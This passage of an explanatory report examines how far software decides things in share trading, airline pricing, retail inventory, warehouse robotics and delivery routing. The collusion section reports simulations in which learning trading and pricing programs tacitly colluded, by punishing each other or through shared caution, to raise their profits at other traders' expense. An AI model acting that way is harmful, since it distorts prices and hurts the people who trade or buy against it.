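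When the market opened, seven servers worked properly. The eighth received customers' orders with the reused switch turned on, which started Power Peg. Power Peg had no count of the shares already traded, so it kept sending small orders after the customers' orders had been filled. Another part of Knight's software recorded that the orders were complete, but the router never received that information. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second.

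Senior staff saw a huge position building up in one of Knight's accounts as soon as trading started. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen did not show the limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when volume was high. The account also held positions from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where the new positions came from.

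The technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, so customers' orders activated Power Peg on those servers too. It took about 45 minutes to stop the orders, at an eventual cost of more than $10 million a minute.

Knight's staff had 45 minutes to react, so speed alone does not explain the loss. They could have disconnected the router within minutes if they had known it was the cause, but they had no instructions on when to do so. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the servers could have prevented the episode. Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule, a 2010 requirement that brokers have automatic controls on orders.

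### Citigroup's $444 billion typing error

In May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for the value. Each unit was worth thousands of dollars, so the order came to $444 billion. Software stopped most of it, but the order still shook European markets.

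The trader did check the screen, but a field that normally showed the basket's value was wrong. A data feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and the field read −58,000,000, close enough to the number the trader expected. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader did not look at them.

At 8:56 a.m. a box appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader dismissed every warning the system let traders dismiss, without reading the whole list. A final box showed the value of what remained, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK", which was the third time a person had approved the trade.

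The automatic controls did more, as the FCA's figures show.

| Stage | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader enters the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancel some orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| The execution system rejects others | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspend others after trading begins | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders still free to trade when the trader cancels | 42 | $24.6 billion |

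In the fourteen minutes before the trader cancelled everything, the program sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 0.3 percent of the mistaken basket. An index of European shares fell to just over 4 percent below its previous close within five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million.

Citigroup's execution algorithm targeted the volume-weighted average price, so it spread its sales over the day. That was part of the reason the trader could catch the mistake while most of the orders were still unsold. Waddell & Reed's program had sold quickly and left people little time to react.

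The staff monitoring for such mistakes missed this one. It was a British bank holiday, and the usual monitoring team had handed over to a desk that mainly dealt with outside clients. That desk did not act on 284 alerts about very large orders. It phoned other trading desks and read the news to find out why the market was falling, unaware that Citigroup itself was the cause. A second team's software had filtered out all but eight of the alerts, and that team emailed its concerns 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders. The trader found the error at 9:07 after noticing that another system showed Citigroup owing $800 million of shares instead of holding $1 billion worth. The trader then needed several attempts to cancel the orders.

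Better limits would have stopped the error before it reached the market. Citigroup's New York desk had a hard block on the total value of a basket from 2013, but the firm never added one in London. Staff had also loosened a control that suspended orders in a share after its price moved by 5 percent. They raised the threshold to 15 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed the change for over two years. The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million, and the PRA, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined it another £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024).

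### Harm without a malfunction

Trading programs could also do harm while working exactly as their owners wished. Simulations by the economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji give some support to the Dutch regulator's worry that learning programs might collude. In their simulated market, several reinforcement learning programs trade using private information about what an asset is worth, and they cannot communicate with each other. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of research on how markets work, reports that the programs learned to trade less on their information than they would have under competition, and earned more as a result. Prices became less informative, and other people found it harder to trade.

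A much simpler example shows why holding back is profitable. Suppose two programs both receive information that a share priced at $100 is worth $101.20. Every 1,000 shares that either program buys raises the price by one cent, and both pay the final price.

| Shares bought by A and B | Final price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 and 40,000 | $100.80 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| 30,000 and 30,000 | $100.60 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
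| 45,000 and 30,000 | $100.75 | $20,250 | $13,500 |

The first row is the competitive outcome, in which neither program can gain by changing only its own order. Both programs earn more in the second row, at the expense of the people who sell to them, and the price is further from the share's real value. But that arrangement is unstable, because A can earn even more by buying 45,000.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two ways programs can sustain collusion. In the first, they learn to punish each other. If program A buys too much today, program B buys more tomorrow, and A's extra profit disappears. The second, called "artificial stupidity", requires no threats. Programs that learn in the same way can acquire the same bias. For example, each might try a large order, lose money through bad luck and never try one again. They then all trade cautiously, and they all profit.

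There are good reasons to doubt that real markets behave like this. In the simulations, punishment worked only when prices were not too efficient and the traders' information advantage was not too large. Artificial stupidity persisted in efficient markets, but it depends on programs sharing a bias, and real firms use many different methods. A competitor with a better method could also enter and take the profit the cautious programs leave.

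Time is another obstacle. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, simulated two firms setting prices for goods, a simpler problem than trading shares. Their programs could reach collusion within 50,000 rounds, and in 36 percent of the simulations they learned punishments strong enough to make a one-round price cut unprofitable. At one round a second, 50,000 rounds would take just over two days of US share trading, and at one a minute they would take about six months. Frick's firms were identical, with constant costs and perfectly predictable demand. Share traders face news, changing rivals and a lot of random noise, all of which make it harder to tell whether a competitor has cheated.

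These simulations show that trading programs can collude without agreeing or intending to, but they give little idea of how often this happens in practice. The AFM found that none of the firms it studied in 2022 traded with reinforcement learning, which suggests that such collusion was rare then, if it happened at all. More firms may use the technique now. If their programs did collude, firm-level limits would be unlikely to reveal it, since every order could be ordinary in size and price.

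### Herding among AI agents

Programs that resemble one another can also cause trouble by making the same mistakes. A market can produce sensible prices from many poor guesses if the errors are independent, because they tend to cancel out. Suppose *N* traders each misjudge a share's value with an error of variance *σ*², and the correlation between any two errors is *ρ*. The variance of their average error is

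*σ*²[*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*N*]

When 100 traders make uncorrelated errors, the typical error of their average is a tenth of one trader's. If the correlation is 0.5, it is about 71 percent of one trader's, and adding more traders hardly reduces it. Agents trained on similar data, or running on the same underlying model, may share errors in this way, according to the 2026 survey.

In *Agents of change*, a June 2026 speech, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that trading firms for now mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly. If many AI agents respond to the same event in the same way, they could make a market panic worse. The Bank is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to learn which features of an agent's design lead to this herding, but Breeden gave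 no results.

Breeden also raised the possibility of safeguards like market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. This was a research question, not yet a proposal. Deciding when to use such a switch would be difficult, because a price chart alone doesn't show whether a faulty model or bad news caused a fall. US share trading hit the 7 percent limit four times in March 2020, when investors had good reason to fear the pandemic.

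Breeden was more definite about human approval, doubting that people could realistically approve everything AI agents do. In share trading, approving every action stopped being realistic long before AI agents arrived. One person gave three approvals for Citigroup's order, but there was no limit on the basket's total value, which would have done more good than any of those approvals.

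## Who sets the price of an airline seat?

Airlines have more time to correct their software than trading firms do. A faulty trading program can lose millions of dollars in a minute, but a mistaken fare loses money one ticket at a time, and staff can withdraw it once they notice. People could therefore supervise fares much more closely than share orders. Whether they do depends on the part of booking involved: recording who has a seat, publishing fares, or deciding which of those fares a traveller can buy today.

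### Three systems behind one price

The *reservation system* is the airline's record of its seats and passengers. When a traveller pays, the system creates a booking and reduces the number of seats left. American Airlines and IBM built one of the first, Sabre, in the early 1960s. Like the software that matches orders on an exchange, a reservation system has no discretion, and it sells any seat open at the fare the traveller picks. The British Airways telephone agent on Kurzweil's list took bookings rather than set prices.

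Pricing staff publish the fares. Each fare is a price with conditions, such as how far ahead the traveller must buy and whether the ticket is refundable. Delta (2025) wrote in a letter to three US senators that it files fares several times a day through ATPCO, a company that distributes them to travel agents and booking sites.

*Revenue management* means forecasting demand for a flight and limiting how many seats the airline sells at each fare. Suppose an airline has filed fares of $150 and $400 for the same flight. A traveller who searches on Monday sees $150. Overnight the revenue management software closes the cheaper fare, so the same search on Tuesday returns $400. In this example people set both fares and the software controlled which one was available, whereas Urban wrote that no human determined the price of a plane ticket.

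### From forecast to seat limit

Holidaymakers tend to book early and look for low fares, while business travellers book late and pay more. An airline that sells every seat cheaply will have none left for business travellers, and one that holds back too many will fly with empty seats.

The software first forecasts demand at each fare, mainly from bookings on earlier departures of the same flight. It has to correct those records for past limits on how many tickets the airline sold at each fare. If the airline stopped selling the $150 fare after 56 tickets, the records show 56 sales even if 90 people wanted one.

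The next step is to turn the forecast into a limit. Kenneth Littlewood, who worked for the British airline BOAC, published the classic rule for two fares in 1972. Let *p*₁ be the high fare, *p*₂ the low fare and *D*₁ the number of people who will want to pay the high one. The airline should protect *y* seats for them, where

*P*(*D*₁ > *y*) = *p*₂/*p*₁

An example flight has 100 seats and fares of $400 and $150. The forecast for full-fare demand is a normal distribution with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 12, so demand will fall between 28 and 52 on about two flights in three. The ratio of the lower fare to the full fare is 150/400, or 0.375. Demand has a 0.375 chance of exceeding a point 0.32 standard deviations above the mean. That makes *y* equal to 40 + 0.32 × 12, or about 44, so the airline holds 44 seats for full-fare passengers and can sell up to 56 for $150.

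For each seat, the rule compares a guaranteed $150 with a possible $400. The 30th protected seat has about an 81 percent chance of finding a full-fare buyer, so it is worth about $324 on average. The 44th has a 39 percent chance and is worth about $154, slightly more than the low fare. The 45th is worth only about $142, so the airline does better to sell it at the low fare.

People's choices determine the number 56, though nobody at the airline picks it. If pricing staff raise the low fare to $200, the software will protect only 40 seats. If an analyst hears about a trade fair and raises expected full-fare demand to 50, the software will protect 54, and ten travellers who could have paid $150 will see only the $400 fare.

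Littlewood's rule assumes that all the low-fare customers book first, and that nobody willing to pay $400 will buy the $150 ticket. Airlines attach conditions to cheap tickets partly to keep business travellers from buying them.

Real flights have many fares. EMSR-b, a common method which Peter Belobaba of MIT developed, reduces them to a series of two-fare problems. To decide how many seats to protect from the $150 fare, it treats all the higher fares as one, with their combined demand and average price. If the airline expects 10 customers at $600 and 30 at $400, the average is $450. With the same standard deviation as before, the method protects 45 seats. It then repeats the calculation for each higher fare.

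Connecting passengers complicate this because each takes a seat on two or more flights. Large airlines often use *bid prices*, estimates of how much revenue one more seat on each flight would add across the whole network. The software accepts a booking only if the fare is at least the sum of the bid prices on the route. Suppose the bid price is $120 from Boston to Chicago and $210 from Chicago to Seattle. The airline would refuse a $300 fare from Boston to Seattle but accept $150 for Boston to Chicago alone. A traveller can therefore find the cheap connecting fare unavailable even when both flights have empty seats.

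Airlines also sell more tickets than they have seats, because some passengers don't turn up. If each passenger has a 90 percent chance of turning up and the airline sells 108 tickets for 100 seats, about 97 people will come on average, but more than 100 will come on roughly one flight in seven. The software weighs the revenue from extra tickets against the cost of turning people away. Managers set that cost, including any allowance for lost goodwill. Gate staff deal with any excess passengers, and US rules require them to ask for volunteers before they refuse anyone a seat.

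Some airlines now look much earlier for volunteers to change flights. According to The Business Times' *Dynamic AI pricing could mean fewer cheap airline seats for travellers*, software from Volantio identifies passengers on a popular flight who might accept a voucher to move to a quieter one, and the passengers decide whether to move. If they do, the airline can resell the seat to a business traveller who books late, perhaps for $1,000.

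### What the analysts do

Revenue management analysts usually oversee a group of routes. They decide on strategy, such as whether to match a rival's sale, and check flights the software has flagged as unusual. They can override a forecast or a seat limit, but most limits take effect without anyone approving them.

People could hardly approve every fare. Delta wrote that it has tens of millions of fares on sale at any time. At one second per fare, a person would need more than seven months without a break to review 20 million of them.

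An analyst may know something that the software does not, such as the new date of a postponed concert, but analysts can also overreact to a few quiet days. It is hard to measure whether their overrides raise revenue. On the 100-seat flight, if there were plenty of low-fare customers, protecting 40 seats instead of 44 would lose the airline about $95 per flight on average. Chance variation in full-fare demand typically moves the revenue of such a flight by more than $3,000, so an analyst could make this mistake every day for a year and still see many excellent results.

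Comparing flights that analysts changed with flights they left alone would not solve the problem, because analysts tend to change unusual flights. A better test would be to apply a random half of their overrides and ignore the rest. For overrides as small as this one, the airline would need many thousands of flights to detect a difference.

### What newer models change

The travel blogger Gary Leff explains in *Delta Will Use AI To Cut Costs* (2026) that airlines have traditionally had one group set a grid of fares and another decide which stay available. The analysts' rules could be crude. The Business Times gives the example of raising fares by 20 percent once a flight is a quarter full. Newer systems aim to merge the two jobs and generate a single price for each request as it arrives.

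A simple textbook model shows what an airline can gain from this. Let *b* be the bid price and *q*(*p*) the chance that a shopper will buy at price *p*. The software chooses *p* to maximise

(*p* − *b*) × *q*(*p*)

Suppose *q* falls evenly from 1 when the price is $0 to 0 when it is $500. The best price is then halfway between the bid price, *b*, and $500. The table compares this price with the old two-fare list, under which the airline offers the $150 fare whenever it is above the bid price.

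| Bid price | Price from the list | Average gain per shopper | Generated price | Average gain per shopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $180 | $400 | $44 | $340 | $51 |
| $20 | $150 | $91 | $260 | $115 |

The airline gains in both cases, but the traveller's price falls in the first and rises in the second. Bryan Terry of Alton Aviation Consultancy told Bloomberg, in a report carried by The Business Times, that travellers should expect higher fares on busy flights and lower fares on quiet ones. The table shows the opposite pattern because its old list had only two fares, set far apart. The effect on travellers therefore depends on the airline's earlier fares as well as the new software.

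The best-known supplier is Fetcherr, an Israeli company whose customers include WestJet, Azul and Virgin Atlantic. Its co-founder Uri Yerushalmi told Bloomberg that its models analyse "dozens if not hundreds of classes of variables". When conflict in the Middle East disrupted air travel, the software used data on oil prices, cancelled flights and rivals' withdrawals to reprice flights around the world. Fetcherr says its product raises revenue mainly by filling more seats rather than raising fares, but it has a commercial interest in saying so.

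When a model generates prices, people decide less in advance. Staff using a fare list choose every amount the airline can charge, but with a pricing model they may choose only the target and perhaps a minimum and maximum. They may also find individual prices hard to judge. According to Truthout's *Airlines Are Using AI to Set Personalized, Jacked-Up Prices*, a Fetcherr co-founder wrote in a 2024 white paper that strategies in a pilot with one airline "went beyond human cognitive limits". Fetcherr is a supplier promoting its own product, but if the claim is accurate, an analyst could not meaningfully review those strategies price by price. A maximum fare would still work, as order-size limits do in trading.

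Several competing airlines also buy from the same supplier. In a letter released by the Office of Rep. Chuy García (2025), 24 members of Congress warned Delta that sharing a pricing model with rivals might amount to illegal price fixing. Frick's simulations showed that separate pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without any agreement, so collusion doesn't require a common supplier. A common supplier could make collusion easier if it used one airline's private data to advise another, but having the same supplier doesn't prove that this happens.

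### How much does Delta use it?

Delta has spoken about AI pricing more openly than most airlines. At an investor day in November 2024, its president, Glen Hauenstein, said Fetcherr's system was pricing about 1 percent of the network, according to WFTV's *Artificial Intelligence could determine your individual price next time you fly*. By July 2025 the share was about 3 percent, and Hauenstein told investors the goal was 20 percent by the end of the year. Ivanova (2025) reported in *Delta moves toward eliminating set prices in favor of AI* that the results so far were "amazingly favorable".

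It is unclear whether Delta reached 20 percent. CX Today's *Delta's AI Ambition Puts Dynamic Pricing Back Under Scrutiny*, from August 2026, still gave only the 2025 target, and Delta had declined to comment to Bloomberg the month before. Hauenstein has since retired, and Delta put Joe Esposito, its chief commercial officer, in charge of revenue management.

The percentages are also ambiguous. News reports describe them as shares of the domestic network, of flights or of ticket prices, and these could be very different amounts. If Delta tested the system on quiet routes, for example, it might price 20 percent of routes but far fewer than 20 percent of tickets. The members of Congress asked Delta which measure it meant.

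### Decision support or a "super analyst"?

Delta has described the system differently to senators and investors. Its July 2025 letter to the senators called Fetcherr's product a "decision-support tool" and said that analysts "oversee and fine-tune" the recommendations. Hauenstein had earlier compared the AI to "a super analyst" when speaking to investors, saying it works around the clock and tries to simulate in real time what prices should be. He called the project a full re-engineering of how Delta sets prices. Leff writes that Delta began by letting the system control a small share of its domestic seats under tight constraints.

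In August 2026 Leff reported remarks that Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, made on the podcast *Airlines Confidential*. Leff summarized them as saying that Delta wants constant machine-made decisions to replace slow human ones, in pricing and elsewhere. Bastian's own words were milder than that summary. He hoped that more timely data would lead to "better decisions", including about which fares to offer, and he preferred the term "augmented intelligence" because the technology would make Delta's people smarter. He did not say that software should publish prices without approval.

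Both descriptions could be accurate. Analysts might set a price range for each route every morning and let the software publish any price within it. Delta could then fairly say that analysts oversee and fine-tune the system, and Hauenstein that it works all night. Such a system would be at level 7 or above on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, while one that needs an analyst to approve every recommendation is at level 5. The letter to the senators does not make clear which kind Delta uses.

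In November 2025, members of Congress asked whether Delta accepts Fetcherr's recommendations by default, whether it adopts any of them automatically, and what an analyst now sees on the screen.

Delta's own logs could show whether its software or its analysts set prices. They would need to record when the software made each recommendation, when the price went on sale, and whether an employee approved or changed it in between. If most prices went on sale within a second, analysts were not approving them, and if analysts approved each one in two seconds on average, the approval meant little. The logs would also need to record what happened to bad recommendations, because a low override rate alone doesn't show whether analysts were catching them.

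Tracking fares from outside an airline can't replace such records. Junova, a start-up that claims refunds for travellers when fares fall, monitored 10,000 flights between September 2025 and July 2026. About 22 percent had at least one fare drop after booking, according to The Straits Times' *As US airlines deploy AI pricing tools, start-ups help travellers cash in*. An analyst's decision, a routine update of seat limits or a newer pricing model could have caused any of those drops.

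### Automated prices and personalised prices

The public argument about Delta has mostly been about a different question, whether the airline charges people according to who they are. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) defines *personalised pricing* as basing a consumer's price on that consumer's personal data or on inferences from it, according to Sidley's *Antitrust and Competition Update* (2026). If software quotes $340 to everyone who searches for a flight at 9:15, the price is automated but not personalised. A sales manager who gives a loyal client a private discount personalises a price without any AI.

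Delta denies personalising fares. It wrote to the senators that its ticket pricing "never takes into account personal data" and that it shares no personal information with Fetcherr. Yerushalmi told Bloomberg that Fetcherr's models use aggregated market data.

Both companies' earlier statements give critics grounds for suspicion. Hauenstein told investors in 2024 that Delta would eventually have a price available "to you, the individual". Truthout reported that Fetcherr advertised "hyper-personalized" prices in a blog post that it later deleted. In a December 2025 letter released by Sen. Mark Warner's office, senators quoted Fetcherr's suggestion that prices could reflect a customer's past purchases and long-term value to the airline. These statements are good evidence of ambition, but they do not show that Delta has ever charged anyone this way.

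Delta's denials also vary in what they rule out. In 2025 Delta told WFTV that no fare product targets customers with individualised offers "based on personal information or otherwise". Its letter to the senators and its October 2026 statement deny only individualised prices or offers based on personal data, so their scope depends on what counts as personal data. A frequent-flyer number, for example, belongs to one person but contains no name. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, a booking request in a newer industry format can include this number, which an airline can use to customise flights and prices.

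Leff argues that an airline could estimate what a traveller will pay from the device, the booking channel and the behaviour of similar shoppers. The date can also help. In Travel Noire's *Could Airlines Be Charging You More*, the pricing researcher Mark Tremblay gives the example of an airline that raises fares in a holiday week when it learns from its data that wealthier people tend to book then. He calls this "personalized pricing in disguise", but everyone who searches for the same flight in that week sees the same fare, so the example fits the usual definition of dynamic pricing better.

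Outsiders can test for personalisation more easily than for automation. Two people could search for the same seat at the same second, with only one logged in to a frequent-flyer account, and repeat this hundreds of times. A consistent price difference would be strong evidence of personalisation, though it could also reflect a published loyalty discount. A traveller who sees a fare rise between two searches has much weaker evidence, because the airline may have sold the last cheap seats. In April 2026 a customer complained that a JetBlue fare had risen $230 in a day, and the airline replied on social media with advice to clear the browser's cookies. JetBlue said the reply was an employee's mistake, and it denies a lawsuit's claim that it tracks shoppers to set prices.

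### The FTC's orders

On 28 October 2026 the FTC ordered nine companies, including Delta, United and JetBlue, to report how they use personal data to set prices. The orders use "Super Intelligence" to mean what most people call AI, including products such as ChatGPT and Claude, as The National Law Review (2026) explains. Several published accounts of the orders repeat the term. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FTC orders companies including Delta to turn over data on personalized pricing* (2026), for example, quotes the agency on "analysis of personal data by superintelligence algorithms". AI researchers usually use the word for a system far more capable than people, as Bostrom did, but the FTC's broader use of it is not evidence that airlines have unusually powerful systems.

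The orders are part of a study and do not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Each company has 45 days to file sworn answers, so most are due in mid-December 2026. The FTC has limited power over airlines because the law exempts them from its usual authority over unfair and deceptive practices. The Department of Transportation has that authority instead.

The answers may not reveal how often Delta's analysts step in. The Legal 500's *FTC's Section 6(b) Orders On Personalized Pricing And Pay* (2026) reports that the FTC asks when a company modifies or overrides a price its method produces, but only for methods that use personal information. If Delta maintains that it has no such method, it could answer truthfully without describing its analysts' work. The FTC also publishes confidential answers only in combined or anonymous form, so even a full account from Delta might never become public under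 its name.

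## Who decides what warehouses order and how factories run?

A warehouse manager deciding how much stock to order has nearly the same problem as an airline deciding how many seats to hold for late bookings. Both must commit before they know demand, and both lose money if they guess too high or too low. The largest online retailers face this decision for hundreds of thousands of products or more, and they have handed much of it to software.

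### How much to order

Suppose a shop can order a toy only once before a holiday. It pays $6 for each toy, sells it for $15 and can clear any leftovers for $5. Each toy too few costs the shop $9 in lost profit, and each toy too many costs it $1. Call these costs *c*ᵤ and *c*ₒ. The standard solution is the *newsvendor rule*, which takes its name from a seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. The shop should order

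*Q* = *F*⁻¹(*c*ᵤ/(*c*ᵤ + *c*ₒ))

Here *F*(*Q*) is the probability that demand will be no more than *Q*, and *F*⁻¹ converts a probability back to a quantity. The ratio is 9/10, so the shop should order enough to meet all demand nine times out of ten. If the forecast is a normal distribution with a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 40, that quantity is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. The order is 200 + 1.28 × 40, or about 251 toys.

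The 251st toy has about a 10 percent chance of selling. Its expected profit is about 91 cents and its expected loss is 90 cents, so it is the last one worth buying.

Littlewood's rule for airline seats uses the same calculation. An empty protected seat costs the airline the $150 fare it refused, and a seat sold too cheaply costs it the $250 difference between the fares. The ratio of the second cost to the sum of both is 250/400, which again gives 44 protected seats.

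Most warehouses reorder regularly, so their software calculates a target stock level that should last until the next delivery arrives. It then subtracts the units on the shelves and in transit, and orders the difference. With a target of 251 units, 90 on the shelves and 60 in transit, it orders 101. If a manager expects to sell leftovers for $3 instead of $5, the target drops to 227.

### Amazon's "Hands off the Wheel"

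At Amazon, *vendor managers* used to forecast demand for a brand's products, negotiate prices and place the orders. TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt from a book by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, reports that in 2012 Amazon's leaders began to ask whether people needed to do this work. Standard machine learning methods could forecast sales of popular products but failed on those that sold only occasionally. Ralf Herbrich, who then led machine learning at Amazon, said the methods worked on perhaps 100 or 1,000 of the company's 20 million products. His team tested each new formula by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing the results with what employees had done.

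At first the software only showed its predictions to vendor managers, who made the decisions. In 2015 Amazon named the project Hands off the Wheel, and senior managers set targets for the share of retail decisions to be made without human involvement.

Managers could still override the software, but this became harder. *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (Los Angeles Times, 2018), a Bloomberg report based partly on interviews with current and former employees, gives the example of a brand that tells Amazon about a coming advertising campaign. A manager could once just increase the order. Later, staff had to justify overriding the software and became reluctant to do it. Some overrides also needed a senior manager's approval, according to TheWrap. Loan officers face the same pressure when they have to do paperwork only if they disagree with a program.

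Software also took over some of the negotiating. Suppliers who wanted to run a limited-time sale on Amazon's site used to call their vendor manager. By 2018 they entered the offer in an online portal, which determined whether Amazon would accept it and how many units it would buy.

Neither account gives the share of orders that Amazon places without a person's approval. Kantrowitz writes that automation assists with forecasting, pricing and purchasing or does them entirely, which could describe very different amounts of human involvement.

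Amazon's researchers have since gone beyond forecasting to programs that learn how much to order. In *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics*, Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues (2023) trained one by reinforcement learning on past data. Its reward was revenue from sales minus the cost of stock, and it outperformed traditional methods in a live trial at what they call "a large e-retailer". The program does not fully control what arrives, because a fixed rule may round its order up to a full case or the supplier's minimum, and a supplier that receives an order for 100 units may send only 75.

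### A million stock levels at Alibaba

Alibaba has published more about its system than Amazon has. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that one reinforcement learning program has managed restocking for everything Alibaba itself sells on Tmall, its shopping site, since October 2025. The program covers more than 100,000 products in about 20 warehouses, or over a million combinations of product and warehouse. Several Alibaba employees co-wrote the paper.

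Alibaba usually reconsiders each order every four or seven days. Unlike on a stock exchange, people could review the orders in time, but it would be expensive. Reviewing a million orders a week at one minute each would take more than 400 full-time workers.

A neural network chooses the target stock level for each product, and a fixed formula subtracts the stock the warehouse already has or expects. This makes a badly trained program less likely to order more of a product that is already overstocked. It also made training faster and the orders easier to interpret.

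People decide what the program should aim for. Alibaba combines two measures, the share of days on which a product runs out and the average time stock sits in the warehouse. In one test, a 1 percent fall in the share of days was worth about two days of warehouse time. The company uses these measures because it can't easily measure the two costs in the newsvendor rule. Its sales records, like an airline's booking records, leave out unmet demand.

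The gains were useful but modest. In April 2025 imported products spent about one day less in the warehouse and domestic products about two days less, with no clear change in how often products ran out. Alibaba estimated that this cut its stock by 350 million yuan and would save about 13 million yuan a year in financing costs. An earlier pilot, for which Alibaba had picked products with unusually large problems, cut the time by nine and a half days. The April comparison was with a simulation of Alibaba's previous software, so it does not show how well human buyers would have done.

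### Do managers' overrides help?

A manager who knows about an advertising campaign may be right to override the forecast. In the toy example, suppose the campaign could raise average demand from 200 to 300, and the manager increases the order from 251 to 351. If the campaign works, the override saves the shop about $390 on average. If it has no effect, the extra leftovers cost about $80. The override pays off if the manager is right more than about one time in six. If the two costs were swapped, so that leftovers were the more expensive mistake, the manager would need to be right more than five times in six.

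In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) measured how profits changed when merchants at a car spare-parts retailer could override the software it used for stocking decisions. On average, overrides reduced profit by about 6 percent. They increased profit for products whose sales were still growing, where the software had less history to learn from and the merchants' own knowledge was more valuable.

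The experiment covered a single retailer, so the 6 percent figure may not apply elsewhere. But the results suggest that a company could allow overrides for newer products and restrict them for established ones. Amazon generally discourages overrides, a policy that could be profitable overall but still lose useful information about new products.

Correcting ordinary decisions is also different from catching absurd ones. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca recall in *Believing in Analytics* that unsupervised pricing programs once listed a textbook for $23 million and thousands of other products for a penny each. The penny prices cost some small sellers up to £100,000. A person can notice mistakes like these without being better than the software at setting prices, and a simple minimum price could have prevented the penny listings.

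Some retailers have people oversee their algorithms for both reasons. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues report that at Zalando, a European online shop, algorithms price the vast majority of products, while managers monitor the prices and can override them.

### Robots in the warehouse

Once the stock arrives at an Amazon warehouse, software also directs much of its movement. Amazon announced in 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot and had robots at more than 300 sites. Many of these robots are wheeled machines that carry whole shelves to workers, who pick out the items. A central system assigns each robot its tasks, and no person chooses its path.

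Amazon also announced DeepFleet, an AI model that it said would coordinate the robots and improve their travel time by 10 percent. Amazon Robotics' technical paper, *DeepFleet* (2025), describes more modest models that learned to predict what robots would do next, such as moving forward, turning, loading or waiting. One model trained on about 5 million hours of robot movement. When it simulated the next 60 seconds on unfamiliar warehouse floors, it estimated the share of time lost to congestion with an error of 3.4 percent.

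The paper's models predict traffic jams, and it lists rerouting to prevent them only as a possible use. It says Amazon Robotics hopes eventually to use what the models learn "for applications beyond simulation". By October 2026 Amazon was saying that DeepFleet had cut travel time by 10 percent, according to Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026). If so, the system has moved from forecasting traffic to directing it, but the only evidence for the 10 percent is Amazon's own statement.

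The robots can also affect how people work. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* describes research by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran that compared Amazon's robotic and conventional warehouses, partly using records from 2016 to 2019. The robotic sites had 40 percent fewer severe injuries but 77 percent more minor ones, such as strains, and the researchers found evidence that faster work contributed to the increase. Greenwood warned that robots can "dictate the pace of work", though the pace also depends on productivity targets set by managers.

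### Delivery routes

UPS's routing software, ORION, decides the order in which a driver should visit the day's customers. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017) describes how the company developed it for its 55,000 US drivers. A typical driver makes 140 to 160 stops. Because there are more than 10²⁶² ways to order 150 stops, ORION searches for a good route by changing possible routes and comparing their costs, rather than checking them all. While workers load the vans each morning, it calculates a new route for every van once a minute.

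The first version failed because its routes, which looked cheap on a computer, proved impractical when a team followed them by car. The software scheduled deliveries to businesses late in the day, when drivers were supposed to be collecting parcels from them. It also ignored how workers had loaded the vans, so drivers would have had to search for packages. Some of the map data was also wrong.

UPS's engineers then spent months building routes by hand to work out what made a good one. They limited how far each customer's stop could move from its usual position on the route, and added penalties for left turns and for zigzagging across busy streets. Local planners can adjust the position limits, for instance to keep drivers closer to their usual route when vans are full before Christmas. In this version, planners still chose which van carried each parcel.

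Drivers lost some discretion. UPS had previously taught them to follow a standard route roughly and adjust it using their own judgement. Under ORION, UPS required them to follow the optimised routes after two simulated rides. TDU, a reform group within the drivers' union, complained in *Meet ORION* (2014) that the system took decisions away from drivers and gave managers another tool to harass them.

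A driver can still go around a fallen tree, but it is less clear how often drivers are allowed to leave a route just because they think they know a better one. They may also find it hard to tell when ORION is wrong, because a cheaper route can look like a mistake. Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs* describes a demonstration ride on which the route passed several homes that were waiting for parcels, because the software had calculated that it would be cheaper to come back later.

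Holland and colleagues found that ORION's adjustments to the standard route were better than drivers' on average, and UPS expected to save $300 million to $400 million a year. In 2020 UPS announced a version that recalculates routes during the day as traffic and orders change. UPS still answers to the customer for a late parcel, and a retailer still pays for stock it can't sell, whether a person or software made the decision.

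### Factories with nobody inside

Much factory automation involves no choices. A machine that stamps out the same part 10,000 times can repeat a fixed sequence without anyone watching. At the Japanese robot maker Fanuc, robots have for years built other robots with no staff present for weeks at a time. An unattended factory can therefore leave fewer decisions to machines than a busy warehouse does. Amazon's robotic arm Sparrow, for example, can't just repeat one movement because it has to recognise hundreds of millions of different products.

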